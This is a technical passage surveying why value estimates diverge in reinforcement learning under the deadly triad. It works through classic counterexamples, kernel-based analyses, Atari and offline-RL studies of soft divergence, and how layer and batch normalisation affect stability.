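Asymmetry need not prevent convergence, however. For on-policy value estimation with linear features, the expected update is B(θ − θ*) for some matrix B, which is often asymmetric. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) shows that B has the same symmetric part as the matrix in gradient descent on a convex quadratic function with its minimum at θ*. The antisymmetric part of B moves θ only at right angles to θ − θ*, so it does not affect how fast the distance to θ* shrinks at any moment. The derivation again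 requires states to be sampled from the stationary distribution.

The asymmetry disappears for reversible policies, under which the agent moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) covers this case, in which the matrix DP is symmetric and therefore so is B. Few tasks are reversible in this way, since most involve actions that are hard to undo.

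### How one update changes a network's estimates

Projection becomes unreliable with a neural network because the functions the network can produce generally do not form a linear class, or even a convex one (a class that contains every average of its members). Kang (2026) warns in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the closest function in a nonconvex class may not be unique. Projection can also magnify small differences. If a class contains only the constant functions 0 and 1, the projection sends a target of 0.49 to 0 and a target of 0.51 to 1.

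Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, avoid the projection and calculate how a single update changes the Q-values. To shorten the notation, number the state-action pairs and write Q_i for the estimate at pair i and d_i for its share of the data. The expected semi-gradient update is

θ′ = θ + α Σ_j d_j (TQ − Q)_j ∇Q_j

For a small step, the change in Q_i is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in θ:

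Q_i(θ′) ≈ Q_i(θ) + ∇Q_iᵀ(θ′ − θ)

Substituting the update into this approximation gives

Q_i(θ′) ≈ Q_i(θ) + α Σ_j K_ij d_j (TQ − Q)_j, where K_ij = ∇Q_iᵀ∇Q_j

or, for all pairs at once,

Q(θ′) ≈ Q(θ) + αKD(TQ − Q)

The change in Q is thus approximately the product of the step size α, a kernel matrix K, the data weights, and the Bellman error. The approximation omits terms of order α². K is called the neural tangent kernel, and its entry K_ij measures how strongly an update for pair j changes the estimate for pair i. For a table, K is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the mean dynamics of the previous section. With fixed features, K equals ΦΦᵀ and the formula is exact.

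Each part of the deadly triad affects a different part of this formula: function approximation determines K, the data distribution determines D, and bootstrapping puts Q inside TQ. With a table, a pair that is missing from the data keeps its initial estimate, and any error in it spreads to the targets of other pairs. With a network, updates for other pairs also change the missing pair's estimate, and no data correct it. Achiam and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can follow. If generalisation raises the missing pairs' estimates a little, the targets that use them rise, the network fits the higher targets, and this raises the missing pairs' estimates again.

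### How little generalisation the contraction allows

To find out when the update is still a contraction, Achiam and colleagues hold K and D constant and apply the formula to two Q-functions whose largest difference is E. The new difference at pair i has two sources:

- Pair i's own update contributes at most [1 − α(1 − γ)K_ii d_i]E, provided that αK_ii d_i is less than 1. This is the tabular bound with K_ii d_i as an extra factor.
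- The update for each other pair j contributes at most α(1 + γ)|K_ij|d_j E. The values of Q_j can differ by E and the values of (TQ)_j by γE, and in the worst case these differences add up.

The total is less than E for every pair i if

(1 + γ) Σ_{j≠i} |K_ij| d_j < (1 − γ) K_ii d_i

Achiam and colleagues write ≤ here, but a contraction needs the strict inequality, because equality would only guarantee that the largest difference does not grow.

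For γ = 0.99, the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%, so the combined influence of all other pairs on pair i, weighted by their data, must be less than about 0.5% of pair i's influence on itself. For γ = 0.9, the limit is about 5.3%. For 1,000 pairs with equal data and equal diagonal entries, the average off-diagonal entry must be less than about five millionths of the diagonal one when γ = 0.99. Two similar screens in a video game can easily have gradients that point in almost the same direction, which would make the off-diagonal entry about as large as the diagonal one.

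Achiam and colleagues call their condition extremely restrictive and observe that it effectively requires the algorithm to behave as if it used a table. Under the condition, each diagonal entry of KD is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any matrix with this property is invertible, so K must be invertible too, which requires the network to have at least as many parameters as there are state-action pairs, as a table does. For backgammon, that would mean more than 10²⁰ parameters.

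The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the two-state example with the shared weight, the off-diagonal entry for (A,2) and (B,1) equals the diagonal one. Under the coin-toss data, the influence of (B,1) on (A,2) is 50% of (A,2)'s influence on itself, almost ten times the limit for γ = 0.9. Q-learning still converges, though to the wrong values. The bound assumes that all the cross-effects add up in the worst possible way. In practice, many may cancel or even help, so a network that breaks the condition may still learn well.

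In a real network, K also changes with every update, because the gradients depend on θ, and D changes as the replay buffer fills with new data. Achiam and colleagues prove that a sequence of different updates still converges if all of them share a fixed point and each shrinks distances to it. This result needs a small correction. The product of the shrinkage factors must go to zero, and factors below 1 don't guarantee that. For example, the factors 1 − 1/k², starting from k = 2, have a product of 1/2, so half the initial error could remain forever. Achiam and colleagues also think the updates of commonly used networks are unlikely to be contractions at all. In infinitely wide networks, K stays constant during training, which makes the analysis much easier.

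To test whether cross-effects cause instability in practice, Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm called PreQN. Before each update, it multiplies the temporal-difference errors in the batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel matrix, so that the update moves each estimate approximately towards its own target. On a standard set of simulated robot-control tasks, PreQN trained stably without a target network, and its performance was close to or better than that of the best methods of the time. These results support the kernel explanation, although PreQN cancels cross-effects only between the pairs in a batch, and the network can still generalise to all the others.

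## Which known examples diverge, and what does each one show?

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have known of small problems in which bootstrapped estimates grow without limit. In the ones that can be worked by hand, every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state and action is also zero, and any growth in the estimates is error.

### Two states and one weight

The simplest example has two states with one action in each. Both actions lead to state 2. All rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.99. A single weight θ determines both estimates, Q(1) = θ and Q(2) = 2θ, so θ = 0 represents Q* exactly. Because each state has only one action, the maximum in Q-learning's target makes no difference, and Q-learning is the same as estimating the value of a fixed policy.

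Suppose θ = 10 and α = 0.1. An update on state 1 compares the prediction, 10, with the target, 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The error is 9.8, so θ rises to 10.98. This also raises Q(2) from 20 to 21.96. At the next update on state 1, the target is 21.74 and the error has grown to 10.76.

Updates on state 2 shrink θ, but only slightly. The prediction there is 2θ and the target is 1.98θ, so the error is −0.02θ. Multiplying by the feature, 2, gives a change in θ of −0.04αθ, compared with +0.98αθ for an update on state 1. It therefore takes about 24.5 updates on state 2 to cancel one on state 1.

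If a share d of the updates falls on state 1, the expected change in θ is

α [ d(2γ − 1) − 4(1 − d)(1 − γ) ] θ

which equals α(1.02d − 0.04)θ for γ = 0.99. This moves θ away from zero if d is greater than 0.04/1.02, or about 3.9%. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it. Kang puts 99% of the updates on state 1, which makes the bracket about 0.97. With α = 0.1, θ then grows by 9.7% per expected update, and after 100 updates it is more than 10,000 times its initial size.

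The threshold depends strongly on the discount factor γ. It is 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), which is one third for γ = 0.9 and 0.4% for γ = 0.999. If γ is 0.5 or less, no distribution of updates makes θ grow.

"Off-policy" is a slightly misleading name for the problem here, because only one policy is possible. The problem arises because state 1 appears in the data more often than it would if the process ran undisturbed. Suppose an experimenter puts the agent back in state 1 after every 20 updates, and the agent keeps bootstrapping as if the process had continued. State 1 then supplies 5% of the updates, and θ diverges even though the agent has only taken actions that its policy would take.

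### Removing one ingredient at a time

Taking away any one part of the deadly triad makes this example stable.

- *On-policy data.* If the process runs undisturbed, it enters state 2 and stays there, so d is zero in the long run. Each update multiplies θ by 1 − 0.04α, and both estimates go to zero.
- *No bootstrapping.* The target becomes the complete discounted sum of rewards, which is 0. The expected change in θ is −α(4 − 3d)θ, an ordinary gradient-descent step on the squared error. For any d, θ goes to zero if α is below 0.5.
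- *No function approximation.* In a table, Q(2) moves towards 0.99 Q(2) and so shrinks to zero. Q(1) moves towards 0.99 Q(2) and follows it. This works for every d strictly between 0 and 1.

A target that adds up n rewards before using an estimate reduces bootstrapping without removing it, and γⁿ replaces γ in the formula for the expected change. With n = 10, the threshold rises from 3.9% to 32%. With n = 69 or more, γⁿ is below 0.5 and θ cannot diverge under any distribution of updates.

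### Baird's star

The two-state example has fewer weights than states, but Leemon Baird's star problem, published in 1995, shows that divergence can occur without that limitation. Baird's original version has no choice of action. Several outer states lead to one central state, which leads to itself, and training uses every transition equally often. The version in the standard textbook adds a second action so that an agent following a policy produces the same even spread of updates.

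The textbook version has six outer states and a central state, number 7. The "solid" action leads to state 7 from anywhere, and the "dashed" action leads to a random outer state. The agent takes the dashed action with probability 6/7 and the solid one with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. It tries to learn the value of a policy that always takes the solid action. To correct for the difference between the two policies, updates after a solid action get weight 7 and updates after a dashed action get weight zero.

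Eight weights determine the estimates:

| State | Estimate | Initial value |
|---|---|---|
| Outer state i, for i = 1 to 6 | 2θᵢ + θ₈ | 3 |
| Central state 7 | θ₇ + 2θ₈ | 12 |

All the weights start at 1 except θ₇, which starts at 10. The discount factor is 0.99 and the step size is 0.01. The seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so the weights can represent any values for the seven states, and many settings of the weights give the correct value of zero in every state.

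The estimates diverge even if the algorithm updates all seven states at once, using exact expected targets computed from the transition probabilities, so neither sampling noise nor the order of the updates can be the cause. In the first sweep, the target for each outer state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so the error is 8.88. The sweep raises each outer estimate by 0.127 and the central estimate by 0.151. The outer targets therefore rise by 0.150, more than the outer estimates do, and the error grows to 8.90. After 1,000 sweeps, θ₈, the weight that all the states share, has grown from 1 to about 335.

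Because of the features, an update on one outer state raises that state's own estimate by 5 units for each unit of error, the estimates of the other outer states by 1, and the central estimate by 2. A single update is harmless because the state's own estimate rises more than its target does. But updates on all six outer states together raise each outer estimate by 10 and the central estimate by 12, so each target rises by 0.99 × 12, which is more than 10. Five outer states would also cause divergence, but with four, the outer and central estimates would each rise by 8 and the estimates would converge.

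Baird's star also becomes stable if the updates follow the distribution of the policy that the agent is learning about. In the long run that policy stays in state 7, so only state 7 receives updates, and its estimate falls to zero. The updates also lower θ₈, so starting from the weights above, the six outer estimates settle at −1.8 instead of zero. The error bound for on-policy learning from the previous section still holds, because it gives no weight to states that are missing from the data.

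The star becomes an example for Q-learning if the solid action keeps the features above and a table stores the dashed action's values, starting at 1. The solid action then always has the highest estimate in state 7, so the maximum in the target is that estimate, and the solid action's estimates grow exactly as before. Q* is zero for every state-action pair, which the weights and table can represent.

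The star example diverges only if the agent usually takes an action that its target policy never takes. An ε-greedy agent stays much closer to its target, the greedy policy. As of 2018, nobody had found a case in which Q-learning diverged with an ε-greedy agent, or proved that no such case exists.

### Fitting every target exactly

With small gradient steps, the targets change before the estimates can fit them. One remedy is to hold the targets fixed, fit them as well as possible, and then compute new ones. This would prevent divergence on Baird's star because its features can fit any targets exactly, so each round would apply the Bellman operator exactly, as with a table.

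The remedy fails when the features cannot fit the targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, proved this with the two-state example. If the current weight is θₖ, the target for both states is 2γθₖ. With equal weight on the two states, the next weight minimises

(θ − 2γθₖ)² + (2θ − 2γθₖ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ − 2γθₖ) + 2(2θ − 2γθₖ) = 0, or 5θ = 6γθₖ. Therefore

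θₖ₊₁ = (6/5) γ θₖ

and the weight diverges from any nonzero starting point if γ is greater than 5/6.

For γ = 0.99 and θₖ = 1, both targets are 1.98. The best fit is θ = 1.188, which gives an estimate of 1.188 for state 1, below the target, and 2.376 for state 2, above it. Only the estimate for state 2 enters the next targets, so they rise to 2.352. Fifty rounds multiply the weight by about 5,500.

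Uneven data change the condition. If state 1 has weight d in the fit, each round multiplies θ by γ(4 − 2d)/(4 − 3d). For γ = 0.99, this factor exceeds 1 when d is above 3.9%, the same threshold as for small steps. The thresholds match because this problem has only one learned weight and its estimates grow without changing sign, but they can differ in other problems. In Lee and Lim's example from the previous section, full fits diverged while small steps converged.

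In a textbook variant, the process ends with probability ε at each step from state 2. The factor becomes γ(6 − 4ε)/5, so raising ε acts like lowering the discount factor. If ε is at least 1/4, the method converges for every γ below 1.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy contrast their example with an earlier one by Dimitri Bertsekas, in which the weights converge, but to a much worse approximation than the features allow. They also note that similar examples with several actions can produce poor policies. That cannot happen in the hand-worked examples so far, where every reward is zero. All policies are then equally good, so the greedy policy stays optimal however large the estimates become.

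### On-policy data with a nonlinear function

Sutton pointed out to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that their two-state example would stop diverging if the states were sampled by following the process itself. They credit his remark with starting the work that led to their 1997 proof that on-policy learning converges with linear features. The same paper gives an example where on-policy learning diverges with a nonlinear function.

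In this example, three states form a cycle. At each step the process stays where it is or moves to the next state, each with probability 1/2. It spends a third of its time in each state, and the data contain the states in the same proportions. All rewards are zero, and the agent estimates state values.

A single parameter θ determines the three estimates, which always sum to zero. Taken as a point in space, the estimates therefore lie in a plane that contains the correct answer, (0, 0, 0). As θ increases, the point slowly spirals outward around (0, 0, 0). Its angle is (√3/2)θ and its distance from (0, 0, 0) is r₀ exp(εθ), where r₀ is the distance at θ = 0 and ε is a small positive constant.

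The Bellman operator multiplies the triple's distance from the centre by γ/2 and turns it by 60° in the direction of the spiral. The target is thus much closer to the centre than the estimate is, but it is also further round. Relative to the estimate, the target lies r(1 − γ/4) inward and r(√3/4)γ sideways. A small increase in θ moves the estimate outward at rate εr and sideways at rate (√3/2)r. The semi-gradient update multiplies matching components and adds them, and the mean dynamics are

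dθ/dt = (r²/3) [ 3γ/8 − ε(1 − γ/4) ]

For γ = 0.9, the bracket is positive if ε is less than about 0.435, so θ increases forever and the estimates move outward. With ε = 0.05, every full turn multiplies their distance from the centre by about 1.44. Moving sideways along the curve brings the estimate closer to its target despite the small outward movement, but the target then moves too.

The one-way cycle causes the rotation. If the process stayed in its current state with probability 1/2 and moved to each of the other two states with probability 1/4, the Bellman operator would move the triple inward by the same amount without rotating it. The term 3γ/8 would disappear, θ would decrease, and the estimates would approach zero.

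The function in this example is infinitely differentiable, so smoothness does not guarantee convergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the mean dynamics and did not give a full proof for the noisy algorithm. They also left open whether the same thing could happen with a standard neural network.

*Geometric Insights Into The Convergence Of Nonlinear TD Learning* identifies a set of functions whose geometry suits TD learning in any environment. The set includes networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the worst case, the solution is about as good as the one linear features would give. The analysis covers on-policy value estimation with noiseless updates and very small steps, so it offers some reassurance about networks in the spiral example's setting but does not cover Q-learning from a replay buffer.

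Removing one part of the deadly triad does not always prevent divergence. Convergence is proven for tables and for on-policy value estimation with linear features, but the spiral example still diverges. Without bootstrapping, learning is ordinary regression on observed returns, with a fixed loss to minimize, though a network may stop at a poor local optimum.

### Divergence in ordinary control tasks

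The examples above were built to diverge. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1995) provided evidence that the problem also arises in less artificial tasks. Boyan and Moore computed Bellman targets for a random sample of states, fitted a function to those targets, and repeated the process. Their tasks had costs instead of rewards, so the agent looked for the action with the lowest estimate.

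In the simplest task, an agent moves around a square in steps of length 0.05, each costing 0.5, until it reaches the goal in one corner. The optimal cost is exactly linear in the two coordinates, so linear regression can represent it. With linear regression on 256 states, the method took more than 500 rounds to find an optimal policy. With quadratic regression, it diverged, even though quadratic functions include every linear function and fitted the targets more closely in each round.

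The problem came from fitting the intermediate cost functions. After a few rounds, the correct estimates are flat over most of the square and fall towards zero near the goal. A quadratic function fitted to this shape also bends down in the opposite corner, where it underestimates the cost. In the next round, these low estimates reduce the estimates for neighbouring states, so the error spreads. The final policy sent the agent away from the goal.

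Boyan and Moore also tested neural networks and locally weighted regression, which fits each point mainly to nearby data. They added a version of the square with puddles that incur a penalty, and a task in which a car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another.

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Local regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Lucky | Diverged | Good | Lucky |
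| Square with puddles | Not reported | Not reported | Diverged | Diverged |
| Car on the hill | Not reported | Not reported | Good | Diverged |

"Good" means that the function fitted every intermediate target accurately and converged to the optimal costs. "Lucky" means that it fitted the targets badly but still ended with an optimal policy. In the puddle task, local regression reliably diverged even though it could fit the optimal costs almost perfectly. A function class that can closely approximate the optimal costs may still be unable to represent the intermediate targets.

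Boyan and Moore's remedy reduced the bootstrapping. Their Grow-Support algorithm starts from the goal and gradually adds states to the training set. It accepts a new state only after simulating the greedy policy from a neighbouring state and checking that the policy reaches the goal at about the predicted cost. Grow-Support found near-optimal policies for every combination in the table, but all these tasks were deterministic. Each check would need many simulations if outcomes were random.

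Sutton (1995, published 1996) replied to Boyan and Moore in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reporting good results on the same control tasks and on a larger one. Sutton used sparse coarse coding, in which each feature is active only in a small region and the regions overlap. An update changes the estimates for nearby states but not distant ones, which limits the interactions between states that cause divergence in Baird's star example. The agent also learned on-policy, from the states it visited, whereas Boyan and Moore had sampled states at random.

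Sutton's results show that bootstrapping with function approximation can work on tasks where Boyan and Moore had seen it fail. Because Sutton changed both the features and the data, it is unclear which change mattered more. When Sutton replaced the bootstrapped targets with complete returns, performance was always substantially worse.

| Example | Function approximation | Bootstrapping | Off-policy data | Claim it rules out |
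|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, small steps | Linear, one weight | Yes | Yes, if state 1 has over 3.9% of updates | Small enough steps prevent divergence |
| Baird's star | Linear, more weights than states | Yes | Yes | Divergence requires noise or too few features |
| Two states, exact fits | Linear, one weight | Yes | Yes, both states weighted equally | Fitting each set of targets fully prevents divergence |
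| Spiral | Nonlinear, one parameter | Yes | No | On-policy data are enough for any smooth function |
| Boyan and Moore's tasks | Linear, quadratic, local regression and neural networks | Yes | Yes, states sampled at random | A richer function class is always safer |

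## Do deep Q-networks diverge in practice?

On Atari games, the value estimates of deep Q-networks almost never grow without limit, but they often grow far beyond any value the game allows. This happens more often with some update rules than with others, and it gets worse when an agent trains for a long time on the same data. Normalising the network's activations prevents much of the growth.

### Soft divergence on Atari games

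Van Hasselt and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2018. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, for about 20 million frames per run. All the agents clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true action value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They counted a run as soft divergence if its largest estimate exceeded 100.

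The update rules differed in which network chose the best next action and which one supplied its value. "Copy" here means the target network.

| Update rule | Chooses the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Copy | Current network | 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current network | Copy | About 10% |
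| Target Q-learning | Copy | Copy | Under 33% |

Taking the target value from a copy of the network helps because an update cannot immediately raise its own target. Choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another reduces the upward bias of the maximum, because the second network is less likely to share the error that made the action look best.

The other settings varied the three parts of the deadly triad:

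- *Bootstrapping.* With plain Q-learning and one-step targets, 94% of runs showed soft divergence. With ten-step targets, 21% did. The longer targets include rewards that followed the actions of older policies, with no correction for this, so they no longer aim exactly at Q*.
- *Off-policy data.* Prioritised replay draws transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from what the current policy would produce. Between uniform replay and the strongest prioritisation, the share rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.
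- *Function approximation.* The smallest networks showed soft divergence in 53% of Q-learning runs and larger ones in 67%. For double Q-learning, size made little difference.

Van Hasselt and colleagues stated six hypotheses in advance, and five held. Unbounded divergence was rare, and target networks, corrections for overestimation, longer returns and weaker prioritisation all reduced soft divergence. The hypothesis that larger networks would diverge less did not hold, although larger networks played better.

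No run produced the undefined numbers that result from arithmetic overflow. Estimates often passed a million early in training and then fell back below 100. The two-state example from the previous section behaves similarly if it has one more learnable parameter, u, so that the estimates are θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). With γ = 0.99, equal updates on both states and small steps from θ = 1 and u = 0, the estimates climb above 2,000 while u rises towards 48. At u = 48, the estimates are 49θ and 50θ, and both targets are 49.5θ. The update on state 1 pushes θ up in proportion to 49 × 0.5 = 24.5, and the update on state 2 pushes it down in proportion to 50 × 0.5 = 25. The downward push is larger, so θ shrinks to zero.

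Runs with unrealistic value estimates usually scored badly, but some Q-learning agents played well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the actions were still ranked roughly correctly. The best-scoring configuration used plain Q-learning with ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay.

If a run's value estimates stay below 100, they are bounded, but that is not evidence that they converge to Q* or anything else. Attainable values in most games are much smaller than 100, and nobody can compute Q* for an Atari game to check the estimates.

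### Exact tests on small problems

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) built "unit tests" from eight problems small enough that Q* can be computed, including mazes, a pendulum and a random graph of 256 states. In the most exact version, the program calculates the Bellman target for every state-action pair from the known transition probabilities, fits the network to all the targets, and repeats. This removes sampling error and exploration, so any remaining error comes from the network and the bootstrapping.

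Fu and colleagues compared the final estimates with the best approximation to Q* that the same network could represent. The estimates from small networks were much further from Q* than the best approximation was, so bootstrapping had added a large error. The gap was small in large networks. Only 0.9% of experiments diverged, meaning that the largest estimate exceeded ten times the largest value in Q*.

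These results agree with the theory. A large network can match almost any set of targets, so each round comes close to applying the Bellman operator T exactly, and T is a contraction. If the network misses its targets by at most δ in every round, a round that starts with a largest error of E ends with one of at most γE + δ. Over many rounds, this bound approaches δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ for γ = 0.99.

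The bound rules out divergence only if δ stays bounded. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues use the bound to argue that a linear function cannot diverge when every pair has some data, but the two-state example with equal weights is a counterexample. In that example, the best fit misses the target for state 1 by 0.8γθ, so δ grows with the estimates.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about network size. In the exact tests, every state-action pair had data, and the network fitted each set of targets before the targets changed. The Atari agents took small gradient steps on sampled transitions, so a large network could generalise badly to pairs missing from the sample.

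Fu and colleagues also found that moving targets and shifting data did little harm on their own. Training worked best on data spread widely over states and actions, even when the distribution changed a lot between rounds. But taking too many gradient steps on each sample lowered the agents' returns.

### Self-excitation in a fixed dataset

An agent that explores can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, getting a lower reward than expected, and adding that transition to its data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't make this correction, even though its targets still use the values of actions missing from the dataset.

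*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains the divergence as self-excitation, a feedback loop like the one Achiam and colleagues described. In this loop, the target moves away faster than the prediction approaches it.

Let X be the recorded pairs, and X* the next states paired with their greedy actions. Let u be the vector of differences between predictions and targets. In terms of the kernel K, which measures how strongly an update for one pair changes the estimate for another, each small step with learning rate η gives

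u ← (I + ηA)u, where A = γK(X*,X) − K(X,X)

The errors grow without limit if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. For a single recorded pair x, this condition is γK(x*,x) > K(x,x). In the two-state example with updates only on state 1, K(x*,x) is 2 and K(x,x) is 1, so the estimates diverge if γ is above 1/2, as before.

Yue and colleagues tested the condition on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot-control data. When they varied the discount factor, the runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million.

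With fixed features, the estimates would grow exponentially. A network's estimates can grow even faster because its growing parameters also enlarge the kernel. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient steps, the theory predicts that the inverse of the error falls linearly and reaches zero at a finite time. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when the network's outputs and parameters became undefined. For a three-layer network trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, the theory predicts that the estimates grow as the cube of time, and the experiments matched this too.

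The analysis assumes that the greedy actions stop changing and that the kernel settles into a fixed pattern, apart from its overall size. Yue and colleagues observed both in their runs but could not explain them. They also left out target networks. The eigenvalue can therefore be used to detect divergence during training, but not to identify in advance which networks are safe.

They attributed the harmful generalisation to ReLU networks becoming almost linear far from the data. In a two-dimensional illustration, an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) had an effect about 4.5 times as strong at the distant point (4, 4). Greedy actions in the diverging runs drifted to the edge of the permitted range, where such effects are largest.

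Many offline methods prevent divergence by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, which can hurt performance when those actions are poor. In a large simulated maze, a weak constraint gave a decent score at first, but the values then diverged and the score fell to zero. A strong constraint kept the values stable, but the agent never got out of the maze. Yue and colleagues added layer normalisation, explained below, and could then keep the weak constraint without divergence.

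Layer normalisation helped most when data was very scarce. With a random 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, it raised the total scores of two established methods, CQL from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC from 70 to 228. In these small samples, the state reached by one transition rarely had a recorded transition of its own. With the full datasets, layer normalisation changed the scores only slightly.

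### Many updates per sample

An agent that collects its own data can have the same problem if it trains too much between new samples. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Van Hasselt and colleagues used one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. Researchers who want the agent to learn more from each sample now use ratios of 8 or 32.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) had an agent collect 1,000 random samples and train on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before continuing normally. Its Q-value estimates started at a reasonable level and then diverged, even for the state-action pairs in the data. The longer this initial training lasted, the longer the agent usually took to start learning afterwards.

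The algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which handles continuous actions by training a second network, the actor, to choose them. The value estimates diverged even though SAC uses a target network and takes the smaller of two estimates to counter overestimation. When Hussing and colleagues forced the actor to stay close to the recorded actions, the divergence was much smaller but did not disappear. They concluded that unfamiliar actions probably start the divergence and that the optimiser's momentum then amplifies it.

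The same thing happened in ordinary training at a ratio of 32 on a simulated humanoid. Estimates diverged at unpredictable times, and the error on the training data became very large. Overfitting would have made that error small, so it cannot fully explain the divergence.

To prevent divergence, Hussing and colleagues divided the output of the last hidden layer by its length, so that only the final layer's weights set the scale of the values. This eliminated the divergence in the 1,000-sample experiment. On a set of 15 control tasks, agents with this change and a ratio of 8 scored about the same on average as standard agents with a ratio of 32 that periodically reset their networks. Resetting still helped the normalised agents at a ratio of 32, so divergence was not their only problem.

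### How layer normalisation limits the growth

For each input, layer normalisation takes a layer's activations, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) analyse a version that also divides by √k, where k is the number of units. The normalised vector h then has length at most 1 for any input.

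In their network, Q = wᵀσ(h), where w is the final layer's weights and σ is an activation function with σ(0) = 0 and slope at most L. When ‖h‖ ≤ 1, this gives |Q| ≤ L‖w‖, so the earlier layers cannot push the value of any action past this bound, however unusual the action is. The estimates can still grow if w grows.

To prove convergence, Gallici and colleagues use the Jacobian J of the expected update, given in an earlier section. If vᵀJv is negative for every nonzero vector v and every setting of the parameters, small expected steps always move the parameters closer to an equilibrium. Two parts of J can make this fail. One contains the network's second derivatives, and its size shrinks like 1/√k as the layer gets wider. The other is

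E[γab − b²], with a = vᵀ∇Q′ and b = vᵀ∇Q

With off-policy data, a can be much larger than b, which makes γab − b² positive. But it is at most γ²a²/4 for any b. For the final weights, the gradient is σ(h), whose length is at most L, so the expression is at most (γL/2)²‖v‖² under any data distribution. A penalty that pulls w towards zero with a coefficient above (γL/2)² outweighs it.

The resulting theorem states that the parameters converge in mean square to an equilibrium of the penalised update. It assumes the following:

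- The agent evaluates a fixed target policy, so the targets do not contain Q-learning's maximum.
- The data come from a fixed distribution that covers all state-action pairs, or from a Markov chain that approaches its stationary distribution geometrically fast.
- States, actions and rewards are bounded, the parameters stay in a bounded convex set that contains an equilibrium, and the update changes smoothly enough with the parameters and data.
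- The activation functions are twice continuously differentiable with bounded second derivatives, which excludes ReLU.
- The normalised layer is wider than some finite threshold, which the theorem does not specify.
- The penalty applies to all the weights, and the step sizes meet the same two conditions as in the tabular theorem.

The equilibrium can be far from the correct values. With one state, one action, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. With L = 1, the penalty coefficient must exceed 0.495² ≈ 0.245. If the normalised features have length 1, the estimate settles where 1 − 0.01Q = 0.245Q, which gives Q ≈ 3.9. Gallici and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty pulls the solution towards zero, and recommend using the penalty sparingly.

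In practice, Gallici and colleagues needed the penalty only for Baird's star, where layer normalisation provided most of the stability and a small penalty provided the rest. This contradicts Yue and colleagues, who reported that their normalisation alone was enough for Baird's star. Gallici and colleagues used no penalty in the other environments, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

Their algorithm, PQN, trains without a target network or a large replay buffer. It runs many copies of the environment in parallel and learns from the latest transitions. After 400 million frames per game, it reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games. It matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, in about one-fiftieth of the computing time, though it needed somewhat more frames.

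Layer normalisation clearly improved PQN's scores, but PQN also weakens two parts of the triad. Its data come from the current exploration policy, which makes training less off-policy, and its targets mix returns of several lengths, which reduces bootstrapping. PQN scored much worse with one-step targets. Its success therefore does not show that layer normalisation alone would stabilise one-step Q-learning from old data.

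### When batch normalisation helps and when it causes divergence

Batch normalisation normalises each unit's output using a mean and standard deviation. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. The estimate for an action can therefore depend on the mode and on the other inputs in the batch.

Using batch normalisation in the wrong mode can cause divergence by itself. Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied CrossQ, an actor-critic method that uses a variant of batch normalisation and has no target network. CrossQ trains its value network on a mixture of replayed actions and the actor's current ones. When Wang and colleagues updated the actor in training mode, the batch contained only current actions, so its statistics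 did not match those from the value network's training. The runs often diverged or produced undefined numbers. They were stable in evaluation mode, and also in training mode when the batch included replayed actions.

In another method, DRQv2, the same mistake lowered the final reward on a simulated walking task from 891 to 134. Larger batches barely helped, which suggests that the mismatch caused the drop, not random variation between batches. On three Atari games, where actions are discrete, the choice of mode had little effect on the actor's update.

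On Atari, the effect of batch normalisation depends on which statistics the network uses when it computes targets. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 26 games with C51, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns. The batch-normalised agent's average score over training was 48% of the unnormalised agent's when the targets used running averages, and 154% when they used statistics from the current batch.

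Gallici and colleagues reported that batch normalisation harmed PQN on Atari. Palenicek and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced the problem to its running averages. When they used batch statistics both to choose actions and to compute targets, the final score on the 26 games was 4.59 times the human level, compared with 4.14 for layer normalisation.

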